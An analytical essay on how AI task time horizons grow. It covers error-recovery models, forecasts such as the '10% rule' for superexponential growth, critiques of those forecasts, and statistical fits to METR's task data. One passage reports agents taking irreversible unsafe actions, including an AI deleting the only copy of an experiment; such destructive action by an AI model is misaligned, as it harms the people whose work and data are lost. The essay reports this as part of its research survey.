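Ududec, who works at the UK's AI Security Institute, starts from a more general step model that doesn't require the steps to be independent. He calculates the AI's chance of success on the whole task by multiplying its probabilities of doing each necessary step well enough, given that it did the earlier steps well enough. This is equivalent to adding up the steps' surprisals, which are the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. A step with a 99% chance of success has a surprisal of about 0.01, and the AI has a 50% chance of success on the whole task when the surprisals add up to about 0.69.

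He then assumes that this sum grows roughly as a power of the task's length, and lets it differ between AIs and between tasks. This is the Weibull curve with an allowance for unusually easy and hard tasks. The fit removed one pattern that METR's equation leaves unexplained, in which groups of AIs do better or worse than predicted on the same tasks. A similar pattern among the tasks remained, and he doesn't know why.

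The assumed power matters most for growth. If every AI has the same power and the AI's own term improves steadily, the horizon grows exponentially. Ududec made the difficulty curve straight on this statistical model's scale, just as METR's is straight on the logit scale.

In *a slightly mechanistic theory for exponentially increasing*, a post about METR's chart, Oly Sourbut suggests why the hazard might keep falling. He pictures a task as a handful of subtasks drawn from a large pool. An AI's hazard rate is the fraction of the pool it can't handle, even after retrying. Longer tasks draw more subtasks, so they are more likely to include one the AI can't handle. His best guess is that this fraction shrinks as a power of the amount of relevant training data. If developers increase that data exponentially, the hazard falls exponentially and the horizon grows exponentially. If the data grows more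 slowly, horizons should too.

Sourbut offers this as a guess, and the step from data to hazard is the least certain part. But his picture of the pool suggests ways that D could bend. Long tasks would be easier than their length suggests if they repeat similar work or offer more routes to the goal, and harder if they need more planning and coordination.

Repetition could have a large effect, because an AI that can format one table can usually format a hundred. A task's difficulty then depends on how many different challenges it contains. If that number grows as the 0.6th power of the task's length, the success rate follows a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, and horizons still grow exponentially. Difficulty reaches a ceiling only under the stronger assumption that, beyond some length, further work brings hardly any new challenges. An AI with at least a 50% chance of handling all the challenges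 in the domain would then have an infinite 50% horizon.

### Does accuracy stay constant over a long task?

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of constant accuracy with a task whose steps are all equally hard. They gave each AI a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn, the AI received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, so any failure came from not carrying out simple instructions repeatedly.

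They ran open AIs from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 4 to 32 billion parameters, on 100 versions of the task. The AIs had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy started near 100% and fell as the task went on, whereas a constant accuracy would have to be only about 95% per step to produce a horizon that short. The researchers scored each update separately, so an error in an earlier total didn't automatically make later updates count as wrong.

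Part of the decline comes from the growing length of the text that the AI has to process. To isolate another cause, the researchers rewrote the AI's previous answers to contain a chosen proportion of errors and measured its accuracy on turn 100. The AI made more new errors when the history contained more of them, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Larger size fixed the problem with long text but not self-conditioning. Very large AIs such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but still got worse when the history contained mistakes.

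Reasoning before answering removed the effect in the Qwen3 AIs, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. It also greatly increased how many additions an AI could do in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't do four without reasoning, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, could do more than 100. The researchers then looked for the most additions each leading AI of 2025 could do with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, Grok 4 reached 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120.

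Without reasoning, the hazard per step rises with task length, whereas the Weibull fits to METR's data show it falling. These results don't conflict, because every step of the running sum is equally hard, while METR's long and short tasks are different tasks. When the hazard rises, first-step accuracy must improve by more than 0.69 logits to double the horizon. Eliminating self-conditioning removes this extra requirement and can make horizons jump, but only once. If accuracy is then constant from step to step, the simple step model applies and growth is exponential.

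The researchers point out that adding numbers leaves out much of what makes real work hard, and that their measure doesn't credit an AI for correcting its mistakes. Step counts also don't compare well across domains. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes a benchmark of task families with increasing numbers of steps. AIs acting in a physical or simulated world may break down after a few actions, while web-browsing AIs can remain reliable at similar counts. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent errors a "useful null model" but not an established law. It describes a split between runs that go fine and runs that derail completely, with no reliable way to predict which will happen.

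### Recovery from errors

Long projects depend on noticing and fixing errors, but every model so far that treats a single error as fatal leaves out this skill. Forecasters who expect faster-than-exponential growth often cite general agency skills like this one. A small invented model shows how recovering from errors could make the horizon infinite.

At each step the AI is either on track or off track. If it is on track, it goes off with probability e. If it is off track, it recovers with probability r. It succeeds if it is on track at the end. Starting on track, its chance of success after n steps is

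r/(e + r) + [e/(e + r)] × (1 − e − r)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer, so success levels off at r/(e + r) instead of falling to zero. If r is at least e, that level is 50% or more and the 50% horizon is infinite. If r is less than e, the horizon is ln(2e/(e − r)) / (−ln(1 − e − r)) steps. The table shows the results for an error rate of 2% per step.

| Recovery rate r | 50% horizon, in steps | Success rate on endless tasks |
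|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 46 | 33% |
| 0.015 | 58 | 43% |
| 0.019 | 93 | 49% |
| 0.0199 | 147 | 49.9% |
| 0.02 | infinite | 50% |

The horizon grows little until r is very close to e, so its growth is a poor warning of the divergence. It doubles only about twice as r rises from zero to within half a per cent of e, and becomes infinite when r reaches e.

D has a ceiling in this case. The logit of the success rate on endless tasks is ln(r/e), and if this rises steadily, the 50% horizon becomes infinite when ln(r/e) reaches 0. The 80% horizon becomes infinite when ln(r/e) reaches 1.39, where the AI recovers from errors at four times the rate it makes them. Both horizons can become infinite while the AI still makes mistakes, as long as it repairs them quickly enough.

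Any constant rate of irrecoverable errors keeps the horizon finite. Suppose each step also has a 0.1% chance of an irrecoverable error. At r = e = 0.02, the horizon falls from infinity to about 66 steps. Raising r to 0.2 extends it to about 600 steps, but no recovery rate can extend it past 693 steps, where irrecoverable errors alone reduce the success rate to 50%. Better recovery would therefore make the horizon grow rapidly until it neared this limit. After that, doubling the horizon requires halving the rate of irrecoverable errors, so a steady proportional decline in that rate gives exponential growth again.

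*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar invented model in which only an uncorrected error can become irreversible. The AI errs on 3% of steps, and each step it spends off track has a 5% chance of ruining the task for good. Raising the recovery rate from 0 to 0.25 increases the chance of being on track after 100 steps from about 5% to about 60%. By the paper's equations, the same change raises the 50% horizon from about 23 steps to about 132, and even the highest recovery rate the model allows, 0.95, would raise it to only about 455. Faster recovery leaves less time for an error to become permanent, but it can't remove the risk entirely.

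### How often AIs recover in practice

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has the kind of data that such models need. It covers 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, with steps labeled right or wrong in the first two. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Errors cluster heavily, so the assumption of independent steps is badly wrong in these data.

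These numbers can't go straight into the recovery model, because a correct step after a mistake doesn't mean that the AI has repaired the mistake. It may be working sensibly from a false belief or a damaged file. In 84% of the failed runs in these two domains, the last step looked correct on its own. Rahman and colleagues therefore count a run as recovered only if the AI goes on to solve the task, which happened in 30.5% of the runs that contained a first mistake. If the model used the step-level numbers instead, e would be 0.03 and r about 0.60 for software engineering, so recovery would be twenty times as likely as error and the horizon would be infinite. For computer use, r would be about 0.42, again far above e.

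The rate varied widely with the kind of work. Software-engineering AIs overlooked their mistakes 76% of the time, yet solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages pointed them to the problem. Computer-use AIs usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time, because their environment gave them less help in finding a fix. So r depends partly on the environment, and recovery could lengthen time horizons greatly in programming but barely at all elsewhere. But the tasks also differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from the feedback.

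AIs have room to improve at noticing and correcting mistakes. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of AIs, and in 72% of them the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no AI acted on it. These judgements were made by an AI annotator, Claude. Because the study included only failed runs, it can't give an overall recovery rate, but it does suggest that many mistakes persisted because the AIs ignored available evidence. Restoring the AI's state to the moment before the mistake would have been enough to correct it in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the AI would have carried out again.

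Some errors are also permanent. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, and three-quarters of them were irreversible, such as deleting data. One AI that ran out of disk space erased the only copy of a long-running experiment. The scorer still marked that run as solved, so an irreversible action doesn't always count as a fatal error in the test. Erasing the experiment would be fatal in a project that needed the data later.

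The recovery model also assumes that r is the same for ten steps as for ten thousand. In a large project, a wrong early decision may stay hidden for months, while much other work may come to depend on it. If mistakes take proportionally longer to surface in longer projects, r falls with length and success no longer levels off, even if every mistake could in principle be repaired. Recovery can make the horizon infinite only if an AI keeps finding and fixing its mistakes at the same rate however large the project becomes.

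## The argument that each doubling gets easier, and what it requires

Planning, checking one's own work and repairing mistakes matter more in a month-long task than in a ten-minute one. Some forecasters infer that once an AI has these general agency skills, each further doubling of its horizon will take less improvement than the one before. They therefore expect the difficulty–duration curve D to flatten for long tasks, and their equations also give the curve a ceiling.

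### Skills that begin to matter at some length

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, made this argument in March 2025 in response to METR's new graph of time horizons. He reasoned that if an AI can do tasks up to a certain length but no longer ones, it must lack a skill that only the longer tasks need. He expected many of the skills AIs still lack to begin to matter at short task lengths, fewer at medium lengths, and very few at long ones, with none beyond around a few years. An AI would then need fewer new skills to go from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks than it needed to go from six-minute tasks to one-hour tasks. If AIs learn skills at a constant rate, each doubling of the horizon would take less time than the one before.

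In this picture, D(x) is the number of skills that tasks of length x require, and its steepness is the number of new skills each doubling adds. D flattens because each doubling adds fewer new skills than the one before, and it has a ceiling because beyond some length, tasks require no new skills.

Readers questioned the assumption that AIs learn skills at a constant rate. One suggested that skills for long tasks take longer to learn, because examples are scarcer and each one contains more material to process. Another doubted that AIs either have a skill or lack it, since they might keep gradually improving at the same skills. Kokotajlo agreed that many skills come in degrees but thought this changed little.

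The conclusion changes a lot if longer tasks demand a higher level of the same skill. A project twice as long may need better planning but no new kind of planning, and a count of new skills would then miss most of the added difficulty. One reader gave the example of abstraction. Some people get stuck at algebra and some computer science students get stuck at recursion, and each further level seems to take much more study than the last.

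### The 10% rule

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) assigns probabilities to this idea. It accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, and estimates when a company will first have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. Lifland gave superexponential growth a 45% chance, exponential growth 45% and slower growth 10%. Jurkovic gave them 40%, 50% and 10%. In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, a figure Kokotajlo had used as an example the month before.

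Their conceptual reason was that, for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. Under the 10% rule, it is a bit under two-thirds as large. They weren't sure this carries over to AIs, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning. They also cited the faster growth in horizons since 2024, but warned that it rested on few data points.

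If the first doubling takes T months, then n doublings take

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … ) = 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

However large n gets, the total never exceeds 10T. Solving for n gives the horizon after t months:

horizon = starting horizon × (1 − t/10T)^(−6.58).

Lifland and Jurkovic started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland's central estimate was that a superhuman coder needs an 80% horizon of 10 years. At 2,000 working hours a year, reaching that horizon takes 16.3 doublings. These take 73 months at a constant pace and 37 months under the 10% rule, which makes the horizon infinite after 45 months.

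The table shows the same calculation for other requirements. Jurkovic's central estimate of the requirement was 1.5 months, and Lifland's 80% range was one month to 1,200 years. The dates do not include the forecast's other adjustments, such as AIs speeding up AI research.

| 80% horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Months at a constant pace | Months under the 10% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
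| 1 month | 9.4 | 42 | 28 |
| 1.5 months | 10.0 | 45 | 29 |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 104 | 41 |

The two ends of Lifland's range are more than five years apart at a constant pace, but 13 months apart under the rule. If the rule holds, the forecast therefore depends little on how long a horizon a superhuman coder requires, even though that is one of the most uncertain quantities in the forecast.

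### Starting from a millisecond

The date of divergence depends on the first doubling time but not on the starting horizon. Critics of the forecast saw this as a sign that something was wrong. One of them reran the published simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The median date for a superhuman coder moved only to 2035, and the most likely date was still in 2026. Another critic, Peter Johnson, compared starting horizons of 15 milliseconds and four hours, which is nearly a million times as long. The dates in the superexponential runs barely differed.

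Lifland agreed that this behaviour was probably wrong, because the simulation attached the speed-up to whatever horizon it started from. He gave a fuller answer in December 2025, in the section on superexponential growth that he wrote for the AI Futures forecasters' *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. He argues that the ease of a doubling should depend on the horizon an AI has reached, not on the date when someone runs the simulation, so an AI with a much shorter horizon should start with a much longer doubling time.

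The correction is large when the starting horizon is one millisecond. Fifteen minutes is about 20 doublings above a millisecond. If the doubling time is 4.5 months at 15 minutes and each earlier doubling took longer in the same proportion, the doubling time was about 36 months at one millisecond. Divergence is then 30 years away instead of 45 months.

This correction gives the forecast a fixed difficulty curve, as the algebra requires. In the original simulation, the ceiling on difficulty moved with the starting point, so the difficulty of a ten-year task depended on which AI was the best at the time. But once the curve is fixed, the forecasters also have to specify the task lengths at which it bends.

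Lifland thinks the bend becomes substantial somewhere between weeks and months, and he is more confident about it for projects that take years. He estimated how hard various jumps in horizon would be without checking what his estimates implied for the forecast. Comparing the jump from one to four hours with the jump from one to four weeks implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last, while comparing one to four weeks with one to four years implied 30%. By these estimates, a constant 10% makes D bend too much at short lengths and too little at long ones.

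### The doubling difficulty growth factor

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the successor to the April forecast, ties horizons to effective compute instead of calendar time. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted upward for more efficient software. The forecasters measure it in orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases. Each doubling of the horizon requires d times as many orders of magnitude as the previous one, where d is the "doubling difficulty growth factor". The April forecast's superexponential case had d = 0.9, and the December model's central estimate is 0.92.

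If d is below 1, the horizon doubles faster and faster even when effective compute grows at a steady rate, so the forecasters can separate this effect from any speed-up caused by AIs doing AI research. The April forecast had blurred this distinction by calling one of its cases exponential, although the horizon in that case grew faster than exponentially in calendar time once AI research sped up.

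In *Response to titotal's critique*, Lifland expects the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute while the horizon grows superexponentially. Since the index is based on item response theory, he is in effect predicting steady growth in ability and a flattening D. By December he also thought he should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%.

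### The rule as a claim about difficulty

The forecasters don't express their rule in logits, but the conversion follows from the algebra. Let δ be the difficulty added by the first doubling beyond today's horizon. If ability rises steadily and each doubling takes d times as long as the last, the difficulty of tasks x doublings longer than today's horizon exceeds the AI's present ability by

δ × (1 − dˣ) / (1 − d).

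With d = 0.9, this difference approaches 10δ as tasks get longer, which is the ceiling derived earlier.

If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, δ is about 0.6 logits, and the ceiling is 6 logits above today's ability. The table applies the rule to the 50% horizon and compares the result with a straight line.

| Task length beyond today's 50% horizon | Added difficulty, straight line | Added difficulty, 10% rule | Difference |
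|---|---|---|---|
| 3 doublings (8 times as long) | 1.80 | 1.63 | 0.17 |
| 5 doublings (32 times) | 3.00 | 2.46 | 0.54 |
| 10 doublings (1,024 times) | 6.00 | 3.91 | 2.09 |
| 16.3 doublings (80,000 times) | 9.77 | 4.92 | 4.85 |
| Unlimited length | no limit | 6.00 | no limit |

Measurements near today's horizon could hardly distinguish the two curves. If the straight line predicts that an AI will succeed on 50% of tasks three doublings longer than today's horizon, the 10% rule predicts that the same AI will succeed on 54% of them. Telling 54% from 50% with reasonable confidence would take roughly 500 independent tasks of that length, but METR's current set has 228 tasks of all lengths.

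Under the 10% rule, an AI that gains 6 logits would have an infinite horizon, yet it would still fail about 1 in 400 of the tasks that it now fails half the time. If a long project were a chain of such tasks and any failure ruined it, this AI's horizon would be only about 280 times as long as today's. For its horizon to be infinite, the AI would have to repair nearly all its failures before they ruined the project, however long the project lasted. The 10% rule therefore depends heavily on the kind of error recovery described earlier.

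The same 6 logits also imply that today's AI would already succeed on about 1 in 400 tasks of unlimited length. If the rule holds for the 80% horizon, as the forecasters assume, the figure is about 1 in 100. It's hard to believe that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of about an hour, could have completed 1 in 100 projects that would take a person a thousand years. The logistic curve may fail for success rates so far below 50%. Alternatively, D may be steeper than the rule implies over the next stretch and flatten only later, as Lifland's own estimates suggest.

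### Must an AI that outperforms people have an infinite horizon?

In METR's original paper, Kwa and colleagues gave a version of the forecasters' main argument for a ceiling. If an AI has at least an X% chance of success on every task that expert humans can do, its X% horizon is infinite by definition. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if anyone ever builds such an AI, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

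A reader of Kokotajlo's comment offered chess as a parallel. One could rate chess programs by how long a grandmaster has to think per move to beat them. That time would rise steadily for years and then become infinite soon after Deep Blue, because no amount of thinking would be enough to win. A direct measure of playing strength would show no jump. Similarly, an AI's ability could rise steadily while its horizon, which is measured against people, becomes infinite.

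Lifland states the argument slightly differently in *Response to titotal's critique*. He writes that superintelligent AIs would be better than people at every task length and would therefore have infinite horizons. This follows for the 50% horizon only if people succeed at least half the time on arbitrarily long tasks. METR's human testers succeeded on slightly more than 20% of 12-hour tasks, so an AI that succeeded on 30% of them would be better than the testers and still have a 50% horizon below 12 hours.

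This problem is hard to see in human times because they come from successful attempts. Another reader mentioned Andrew Wiles, who took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem after many other skilled mathematicians had failed. It would be odd to call the proof a task that people can do in seven years. An AI that could do half of the tasks that took successful people ten years might well have surpassed human experts already, even though its horizon would still be finite. Kokotajlo replied that the discussion had made him less confident in the argument from definitions and more interested in the one about skills.

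Lifland's definition of success is stricter than METR's in some ways. The AI must finish as quickly as a typical human at the company who does similar work, using only a proportionate share of the company's computing power. A longer task therefore comes with more time and computing power. For this reason, he thinks a superintelligent AI's success rate might rise with task length, or fall but level off above 80%. In either case, its 80% horizon would be infinite. He sees a smaller but not negligible chance that the success rate would drop below 80% at some extremely long task length.

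He tests this with a thought experiment about human coders who work 100 times as fast. Such a coder could make 100 attempts in the time allowed for one. If the attempts were independent and the coder could recognise a success, a 1.6% chance per attempt would be enough for an 80% chance overall. A coder sped up a million times would need only a 1.6-in-a-million chance per attempt. So people's success rate on endless projects would only have to stay at or above some small floor, rather than at or above 50%.

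But the success rate may have no floor. The Weibull curve that Ord reported for people has k = 0.37, and METR's testers succeeded half the time on tasks of about an hour and a half. If that curve continued indefinitely, their success rate would fall to 1.6% on tasks of about 190 hours. A coder sped up 100 times would then have an 80% horizon of a little over a month, and one sped up a million times would have a horizon of a little over two years. These figures are surely too low for motivated experts, because METR's testers had weak incentives to persist and the curve is extrapolated from short tasks. Still, even an enormous speed advantage gives only a finite horizon if human success keeps falling towards zero. Repeated attempts also help less if they fail for the same reason each time.

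Even a sound argument that time horizons eventually become infinite would not establish when D starts to bend. Growth could stay exponential until horizons reach a century, then turn sharply upward. Lifland accepts that possibility but thinks a gradual bend is more likely.

The argument also gives no reason, by itself, to expect powerful AI sooner. One reader of Kokotajlo's comment distinguished two claims. The first is that some known cause will make AIs improve faster on long tasks, which would justify an earlier date. The second is that human-level AI will arrive eventually, so the horizon must reach infinity by then. This second claim assumes that human-level AI will arrive, so it can't help predict when. Someone who had expected a horizon of a few years to be enough for human-level AI, and now learns that it requires an infinite one, should if anything expect it later.

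### Do agency skills make long doublings easier?

A date for the bend has to come from the argument about skills, which Lifland develops further in *Response to titotal’s critique*. For simplicity, he sorts skills into specialised knowledge and long-horizon agency. He describes a project lasting months or years as a loop in which people divide the work into subtasks, attempt one, and then move on, try again or revise the plan. The loop requires planning, judging which directions are promising, dividing up the work, and noticing and correcting mistakes. People use these skills repeatedly within one project.

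He argues that going from a one-minute horizon to two minutes depends mostly on specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000 years to 2,000 depends mostly on agency. He expects agency to take less effective compute per doubling because it generalises better. Long projects require similar planning skills, whereas knowing how to fix a database does little to help someone write a graphics program. Progress across many closely related tasks should therefore come more suddenly than progress across unrelated ones.

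This reasoning has a gap, because two tasks can draw on the same skill and still differ greatly in difficulty. Lifting 50 kilograms and lifting 200 both depend on strength, and people who are good at one tend to be good at the other, but most people who can lift 50 can't lift 200. D becomes flat when longer tasks stop requiring a higher level of the shared skill. If a ten-year project needs much better planning than a one-year project, D can keep rising steeply even though both depend entirely on planning.

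Lifland's description of coding work leaves open whether doublings get easier as tasks get longer. He says a four-month project involves much more planning and error correction than a one-month project, and that this difference is greater than the one between a four-hour task and a one-hour task. That supports his claim that agency matters more for longer tasks. But unless AIs can easily do the extra planning, it could equally mean that doublings get harder at those lengths.

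The argument is stronger if long projects can be split into shorter ones. Someone who can run a one-year project well, keep usable records and check the results might run a ten-year project as a series of shorter ones, each needing about the same skill. D could then flatten, as with the repetitive work discussed earlier, provided the AI keeps the parts consistent and old mistakes don't pile up.

Agency may also be hard for AIs to learn. In June 2025, titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, published a critique of the April forecast. He suggested that an amateur can get through a week-long programming job by following tutorials and copying code, while a year-long job takes someone with years of experience. There are far more tutorials and worked examples for short tasks than for long ones, and AIs learn from huge numbers of examples. If developers need ever more effective compute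 to make up for the missing examples, the time per doubling could rise even where people find the longer tasks only slightly harder.

Lifland's comparison between human projects doesn't address this problem directly, because people don't learn to manage long projects from millions of examples.

### titotal's critique of the evidence

titotal also argued that the forecasters had little evidence for their particular curve. He fitted two superexponential curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers, and the difference in fit was negligible. One had an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other had a horizon of a few months at that date. The forecasters agreed that many curves fit the past. They thought it better to choose one using explicit judgement than to make no forecast.

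titotal considered the speed-up since 2024 weak support for this curve because it could be a temporary burst or the start of a faster exponential trend. *Response to titotal's critique* accepts that the speed-up is not strong evidence and relies mainly on the conceptual arguments. Johnson had objected that the April forecast assumed AIs were already speeding up AI research. If they were, that could by itself explain the faster growth in horizons, and also treating that growth as evidence for a bending curve would count it twice.

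Lifland and Jurkovic originally argued in a footnote that companies were releasing AIs sooner after training them, and that accounting for this would make growth look more superexponential. titotal showed that accounting for it would have the opposite effect, because the shrinking delay makes horizons appear to grow faster than they really do. The forecasters dropped the argument.

titotal also ran the simulation backwards to see whether it would have matched earlier horizons, and the superexponential version did badly. The forecasters traced much of the mismatch to a bug in how they had estimated the effect of AIs on AI research. After they fixed it, the superexponential version matched past horizons better and the exponential version worse. They credit the good match largely to luck, since they hadn't run the check before publishing. The same fix moved their median date for a superhuman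 coder nine months later.

A graph that accompanied *AI 2027* showed a different curve from the simulation's, and described each doubling as 15% easier than the last, not 10%. titotal objected that the forecasters had cited new AIs' results as consistent with a prediction their simulation never made. While preparing their reply, the forecasters found that the graph's code had mistakenly made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon 15% easier, rather than each doubling of the horizon itself. They apologised for the bug, but noted that the graph's curve rose faster in 2025 than a typical run of their simulation, so new results would have looked like stronger support for the simulation than for the graph.

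These corrections show how much of the forecast came from judgement, as the December disclaimer on *Timelines Forecast* openly states, but they don't settle whether D bends. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that any forecast of advanced AI needs judgement. That is a fair defence of making the forecast, but it doesn't independently support a value of 0.9 or 0.92.

### How far forecasts depend on d

The next table again uses the April starting point, with a 15-minute 80% horizon and a first doubling of 4.5 months. Effective compute grows steadily in every row, and each doubling initially adds 0.6 logits.

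| d | Months to a 10-year horizon | Months to an infinite horizon | Difficulty ceiling above the starting horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 168 | never | none |
| 1 | 73 | never | none |
| 0.95 | 51 | 90 | 12 logits |
| 0.92 | 42 | 56 | 7.5 logits |
| 0.9 | 37 | 45 | 6 logits |
| 0.8 | 22 | 22.5 | 3 logits |

A small change in d has a large effect because it compounds over 16 doublings. Lowering d from 0.95 to 0.9 halves the time to divergence, and lowering it to 0.8 halves that time again, leaving only about two weeks between a ten-year horizon and an infinite one. One of the METR researchers told Kokotajlo in March 2025 that they had left superexponential forecasts out of their paper because they could not use the data to choose between a speed-up of 10% per doubling and one of 20%.

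Lifland's estimate of 0.7 for jumps from weeks to years would put the ceiling only 3.3 doublings' worth of difficulty away. If a doubling still added 0.6 logits at a one-week horizon, an AI with that horizon would need only 2 more logits of ability for its horizon to become infinite. It would then succeed on 88% of week-long tasks and half of all tasks that take a person a century. Lifland thinks 0.7 is too aggressive as a general value, partly because it fits past horizons poorly.

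Forecast dates for automated coding show the same sensitivity. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo's central settings give a date of 2029 for an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a leading company's entire coding staff. Switching to exponential growth in the horizon, with his other settings unchanged, moves the date to 2034.

A faster exponential would undo most of that delay. If the horizon doubles about every four months, as it seemed to be doing when he wrote, exponential growth gives an automated coder in 2030. The shape of the curve and the current doubling time therefore matter about equally for his forecast. He is also unsure whether his other settings should stay the same when the shape changes. On a superexponential curve, he can require a very long horizon for an automated coder without delaying the forecast much, whereas on an exponential curve each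 extra doubling in that requirement adds the same delay as the one before.

The April simulation was less sensitive to the shape of the curve. With its central settings, a superhuman coder arrived in January 2027 if the horizon grew superexponentially and in September 2028 if it grew exponentially, a gap of 20 months. The simulation assumed that AIs would soon speed up AI research much more than the forecasters now expect, which probably narrowed the gap.

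In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa accepts that there is a good argument that an AI with general human-level ability would have an infinite horizon, and so that growth would eventually be superexponential. But he points out that there is little data on the value of d, and that changing d alone can move the first automated coder in the AI Futures forecast anywhere from 2028 to 2050. Direct evidence may become harder to get, because longer tasks cost more to make and to time people on. Kokotajlo worries that METR will have largely given up measuring horizons by 2027, leaving forecasters unable to tell whether horizons are heading for infinity or still growing at a steady exponential rate.

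## How difficulty for AI rises with task length: the task-level measurements

The bend that the forecasters expect is a property of tasks, so it should appear in a record of which AIs passed which tasks, even without dates. If D is straight, each doubling of task length lowers an AI's chance of success by the same number of logits, whereas if D flattens, each further doubling lowers it by less. One AI would be enough to test this in principle, but researchers can pool old and new AIs because the same D applies to all of them.

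The effect is small, though. An AI with a one-hour horizon might lose 0.6 logits when the task length doubles to two hours. It would then succeed on 16-hour tasks 8% of the time if D is straight, and 11% of the time if the loss shrinks by 10% with each further doubling.

Success can also fall more slowly because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and averaging over them makes an AI's success curve shallower than D. If difficulties at one length have a standard deviation of 2 logits, success near the horizon falls about a third more slowly than if all those tasks were equally hard. So if long tasks vary more in difficulty than short ones, success will fall more slowly at the long end even when D is straight. A good test has to estimate the average difficulty and the spread separately.

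### A curve in place of the straight line

Nguyen and Fithian ran this kind of test on METR's current set of 228 tasks, using results from 26 AIs. They started from METR's equation with a shared slope and, in their first alternative, replaced the straight line with a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces that can bend but never go down. All 26 AIs share the same curve. METR had already tried monotone splines without improving on the shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because METR fitted a separate spline to each AI.

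Their second alternative is a Rasch model in which every task has its own difficulty. This is the curve's value at the task's length, plus a deviation for the task's family (a group of similar tasks) and a deviation for the task itself. The typical size of each deviation can vary with task length, which deals with the problem of spread.

They also accounted for the similarity between repeated runs of one AI on one task. If runs were independent, the straight-line equation would predict all successes or all failures for about 60% of AI–task pairs, but the actual figure is 83%. Eight identical results are therefore much weaker evidence than eight independent ones would be, and the second alternative gives them less weight.

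To compare the three statistical models, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four groups and predicted the results on the fifth. They scored the predictions with two standard measures of how well predicted probabilities match outcomes, and two that directly penalise errors in the 50% and 80% horizons. They calculated each measure with three weightings of tasks and families, giving 12 scores. Both alternatives did better than the straight line on all 12.

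All 12 scores come from the same runs and overlap heavily, so this result is less decisive than it sounds. Most of the improvement came from AIs of GPT-4's generation, which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual AIs, the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and for the strongest AIs the three fits are nearly identical.

### The flat stretch

The fitted curve is almost flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. On average, a 25-minute task was barely harder for AIs than a 3-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

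Nguyen and Fithian don't explain the flat stretch. They suggest that where difficulty varies widely but barely rises with length, either nobody can predict it well or human time is the wrong predictor. METR's choice of tasks could also be responsible. So few tasks cover the range from one second to 30 hours that the curve's shape depends heavily on which kinds happen to be common at each length. However, the curve did predict task families left out of the fit, so a few odd families are unlikely to have produced the flat stretch on their own.

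The flat stretch shows that D can depart from a straight line, which is some encouragement for the forecasters, but the best AIs have already passed that stretch. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, and by early 2025 the best AIs had passed 30 minutes. With steady ability growth, the horizon would have grown quickly across the four doublings of the flat stretch, then slowed again as D steepened. Someone who measured it correctly halfway across could easily have concluded that it was about to diverge.

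Forecasters expect the bend at task lengths much longer than those METR has tested. Lifland places it between weeks and months, while METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, which is 2.5 doublings short of a month of work and 6 short of a year. There are no results for D between 30 hours and a year.

Even between 30 minutes and 30 hours, where the curve is close to straight, it could still bend gently. Under the 10% rule, D would lose almost half its steepness over those six doublings, but halfway along it would be only about 0.2 logits above a straight line joining its two ends. So the curve neither supports nor rules out the 10% rule at these lengths. The same caution applies to Moss's remark that he saw little curvature.

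### METR's chart as a chart of ability

A straight trend on METR's chart can't show that D is straight, because the chart is very close to a plot of ability, as the R² of 0.996 reported earlier implies. Nguyen and Fithian point out that this match wasn't guaranteed, because a curve further from a straight line would have prevented it.

An invented example shows how a flat stretch would appear on such a chart. Suppose D rises by 0.6 logits each time task length doubles, except for one flat stretch four doublings long. Suppose also that a test's tasks are spread evenly over a range of lengths extending far beyond both ends of that stretch, and that an AI's ability rises from half a logit below the level of the flat stretch to half a logit above it.

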